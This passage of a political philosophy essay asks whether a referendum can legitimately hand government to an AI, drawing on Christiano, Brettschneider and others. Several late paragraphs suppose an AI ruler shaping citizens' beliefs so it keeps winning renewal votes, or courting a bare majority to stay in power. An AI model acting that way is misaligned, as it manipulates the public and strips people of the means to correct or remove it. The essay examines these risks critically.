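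The method of counting would matter even more here than it did for the ferry. Suppose each of the 100 islanders could divide the voting weight between the people and the system, and the results were averaged. If 60 gave all of it to the system and 40 gave it none, the system would hold 60 percent of the weight and win every vote. If only 45 gave it everything, it would hold 45 percent and would still win whenever 10 of the 100 islanders voted the same way. Averaging protected the renters from the homeowners, but here it would let a minority hand over most of the control, whereas an ordinary referendum would require a majority.

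On polling day, a referendum serves the three interests about as well as any democratic vote. No group that misjudges the others can settle the question alone, people can see their own part in making the new arrangement, and the homeowners have to accept that Nadia's vote counts as much as theirs.

Whether an equal vote to hand power to an AI gives citizens an equal say in government depends on how an equal say is defined. According to *On Having an Equal Say*, one of the most widespread definitions is a fair and equal opportunity to influence political decisions. The referendum provides that opportunity for one decision, after which no one has any political decisions left to influence. Kapelner (2023), in *What does it mean to have an equal say?*, instead defines it as a role in which each citizen holds the office of co-ruler and none is a secondary or auxiliary decision-maker. On this view,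 voters who approve the transfer resign from that office and so give up their equal say.

### Thirty years later

Voters can't give up power on behalf of future voters. Suppose a country has 62 equal groups of adults, one for each age from 18 to 79, and everyone dies at 80. The adults vote to hand all power to an AI system permanently. Each year, one group that voted dies and one that didn't turns 18, so after *t* years, *t*/62 of the adults have never voted on the transfer.

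After 30 years, 30/62 of adults, or about 48 percent, would have reached voting age since the vote. If 60 percent of every age group had voted for the transfer, its surviving supporters would make up 31 percent of adults (0.6 × 32/62). After 62 years, no living person would have voted on it.

The referendum corrected for bias only among the people who took part. Voters are likely to assume that their grandchildren will share their preferences, and they won't feel the harms their grandchildren will. They might tell the system to protect car ownership when their grandchildren would prefer quiet streets. A parliament makes mistakes like this too, but the grandchildren can repeal its laws when they grow up. Voters may also misjudge their own later interests. A man of 25 may give little thought to the care he will want at 75, and an irrevocable transfer gives him no chance to vote again when he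 knows better.

The people who voted can regard the new government as partly their own work. Their children will probably find it familiar, which helps make a place feel like home, but they did not help choose it. Some early supporters will change their minds and then live under a form of government they helped choose but no longer want.

Recognition changes in a less obvious way. An engineer who was ten at the time of the referendum might now be forty. Her elders didn't insult her by leaving her out, because ten-year-olds don't vote. But they also decided that she wouldn't have a vote at forty, and her age at the time doesn't justify that. She and her older colleagues are now equal in having no vote, but they helped choose who governs them all, and she has never had that say.

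Defenders of the transfer can reply that every lasting constitution binds people who never voted on it. No living American voted on the Constitution of 1787. But Americans can amend it, although this is very hard, and they elect the people who make laws under it. Germany's constitution stops later majorities from abolishing democracy even by amendment, but it does so to protect people's say, which an irrevocable transfer would take away.

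Stone and Mittelstadt give another reason to think an old vote isn't enough. Writing about automated decisions in areas such as bail, welfare and university admissions, they argue that a relation of power needs new authorization when either the parties or the power changes. Here both would change, because nearly half the governed would be new after 30 years and an updated system might be able to do far more than the one the voters approved.

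### Taking the power back

A country could avoid some of these problems by making the transfer temporary or reversible.

| Form of transfer | Adults who have had no chance to vote on it | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable | 48% after 30 years, everyone after 62 | Nothing |
| Ends unless voters renew it every five years | About 8% just before each vote | Whether the system stays, on fixed dates |
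| A majority can end it at any time | None | Whether the system stays, on any day |

Only the irrevocable transfer creates an AI-run government in the full sense. If the transfer must be renewed at regular votes, people have a say each time, and someone who has just reached voting age waits no longer than she might for a general election. If a majority can end the transfer at any time, people keep final control even if they don't use it for decades. But ordinary citizens must be able to call the vote, perhaps by petition, because otherwise the majority could end the transfer only when the system or its makers allowed a vote.

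A say over who governs is still much less than a say over the law. Suppose five groups of 20 islanders judge the AI system's policies on fares, housing and schools. Each group votes to renew the transfer of power if it likes at least two of the three.

| Group | Fares | Housing | Schools | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Against | For | For | Renew |
| B | For | Against | For | Renew |
| C | For | For | Against | Renew |
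| D | Against | Against | Against | End |
| E | Against | Against | Against | End |
| All 100 islanders | 60 against | 60 against | 60 against | 60 renew |

The system stays in charge by 60 votes to 40, although on each issue 60 islanders oppose its policy. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. It can also happen when people vote for parties, but then a rival party can offer a programme that drops the unpopular policies. Islanders who can only keep or dismiss the system cannot vote for the same system with lower fares.

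Stone and Mittelstadt draw on Kolodny's later work to say what equal influence requires when people elect representatives. Voters must be able to choose their representatives and the policies those representatives will carry out, and to contest decisions afterwards. This requires regular elections, clear mandates and procedures for appeal. If there is only one system to choose, a vote on whether to renew it meets only part of the first requirement.

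The islanders would have more of a say if they could also vote on the system's aims and leave it to find the means, as citizens do with experts in Christiano's account. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest a similar division for automated decisions. A parliament decides who may sell insurance and forbids insurers to discriminate, but it doesn't set each customer's premium. If citizens could set and revise limits like these for an AI system, they would again have a say over the content of the law, and the system would be more like a civil service than a ruler.

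Even a formal power to dismiss the system could become useless. Ten points out that an elected government could control how people form their beliefs between elections so thoroughly that it would probably win even a free vote. An AI system that answered most people's questions could do this more easily than any ministry of information. After 30 years, the islanders might also find that none of them knew how to run the clinic or draw up a budget. To keep a real choice, they would need independent sources of news and enough trained people to take over.

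If the system's objective led it to seek renewal, it would also have a reason to favour the 51 percent it needed and neglect the rest. An AI ruler was supposed to avoid this fault of elected government.

### Can a majority give away everyone's vote?

Suppose 60 islanders vote to hand power to an AI irrevocably and 40 vote against it. Christiano holds that a democratic decision has no authority if it clearly violates public equality, even if the violation is small. In his 2011 reply, he imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in "an election or two". He thinks even this can justify overturning the decision. The islanders' transfer would bar all 100 of them from voting in every future election.

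However, the citizen Christiano describes loses something that her neighbours keep, whereas transferring power to an AI treats everyone alike. Equal treatment alone would not satisfy Christiano, who wants equal shares to be as large as possible.

In his 2011 reply, Christiano also says that every significant group must have a minimum of input. He thinks having a persistent minority violates public equality because the minority has no effective way to influence law and policy, which sets back all three of its members' interests. After the transfer, no group would have an effective way to do so. His theory therefore seems to rule out an irrevocable transfer by a majority, though someone who rejects his view of equality could still ask what makes the transfer unequal.

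The political theorist Corey Brettschneider agrees with Christiano that courts may sometimes strike down democratic laws to protect equality. Unlike Christiano, he argues in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority* (2011) that a law courts rightly strike down keeps some authority because citizens made it democratically. He compares such a law to a promise. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and sees an accident on the way should stop and help, but she still owes her friend something, perhaps an apology or a later meeting. Brettschneider worries that if the law has no authority at all, Christiano must be valuing democracy only for its results.

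Christiano replies that something can be good in itself but only under certain conditions. People usually think pleasure is good in itself, yet a sadist's pleasure in hurting someone may have no value. He then uses the case of the excluded citizen against Brettschneider. If every democratic decision had some weight, that weight should sometimes exceed the harm of one person missing an election or two, but Christiano thinks it never does.

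Brettschneider could answer that the harm of excluding even one person goes beyond the two lost votes, because to exclude her is to tell her that she is not an equal. The disagreement probably makes little difference to whether the transfer should stand, since any weight the referendum has must be set against the loss of every later vote.

It makes more difference to what the 40 opponents owe afterwards. On Brettschneider's view, the referendum would still give them some reason to comply, and they would owe the majority some respect even while resisting. On Christiano's view, they would have no democratic duty to accept the transfer, though they might have practical reasons to, such as avoiding chaos. As Ten explains, Christiano normally confines the loss of authority to the offending law, so citizens must still obey the others. That limit wouldn't preserve the system's authority here, because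 its power to make any law would come from the transfer.

Christiano says a non-democratic institution might be justified in one kind of case, where a majority has denied a minority its basic rights for generations, but only if there is good reason to think that the institution would violate public equality far less. He doubts that human autocracies can meet this condition, because giving power to an even smaller minority is an unreliable way to protect a minority's rights from a majority.

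An AI system is not a small group with its own interests, so his argument about smaller minorities applies less well to it, unless such a group controls it. A system that reliably protected the minority might therefore be better than the democracy it replaced. But this is a case for replacing only a very unjust democracy, and only until the minority could safely share power with everyone else.

### If everyone agrees

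Even a unanimous vote would not necessarily show that people had consented, because, as Stone and Mittelstadt explain, consent counts only if people are informed and have reasonable alternatives. Suppose the island's clinic already depended on the system, and the company that owned the system threatened to switch it off unless the islanders gave it full power. They might all vote yes because they needed the clinic.

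Suppose instead that the vote is free and well informed. Nobody has lost her vote against her will, and nobody can say that her judgment was ignored. Some voters may regret it later, though. A citizen who hasn't voted for forty years can still vote in the next election, but someone who agrees to an irrevocable transfer at 25 can't change her mind at 60. One could argue that adults are entitled to take that risk with their own votes, just as they may make other irreversible choices.

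Voters who hand power to an AI are not entitled to give up other people's votes along with their own. In a country of 50 million adults with the age distribution described earlier, about 2,200 people turn 18 every day, so within a day of even a unanimous vote, the transfer would govern adults who had not consented to it. The law would bar these new adults from voting in any election, and Christiano objects to barring even one citizen from voting in two elections. The transfer would therefore lack authority over the next generation unless they could reverse it.

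The islanders could avoid this problem by letting each person lend her vote to the system and take it back whenever she liked. Everyone would receive a vote at 18, including people whose parents had lent theirs. If 95 of the 100 islanders lent their votes, the system would decide almost everything, but its power would depend on choices that each of them could reverse. The other five could vote against it for years without changing any law. To win, they would have to persuade enough of their neighbours to take back their votes and join them, just as any minority in a democracy has to win people over.
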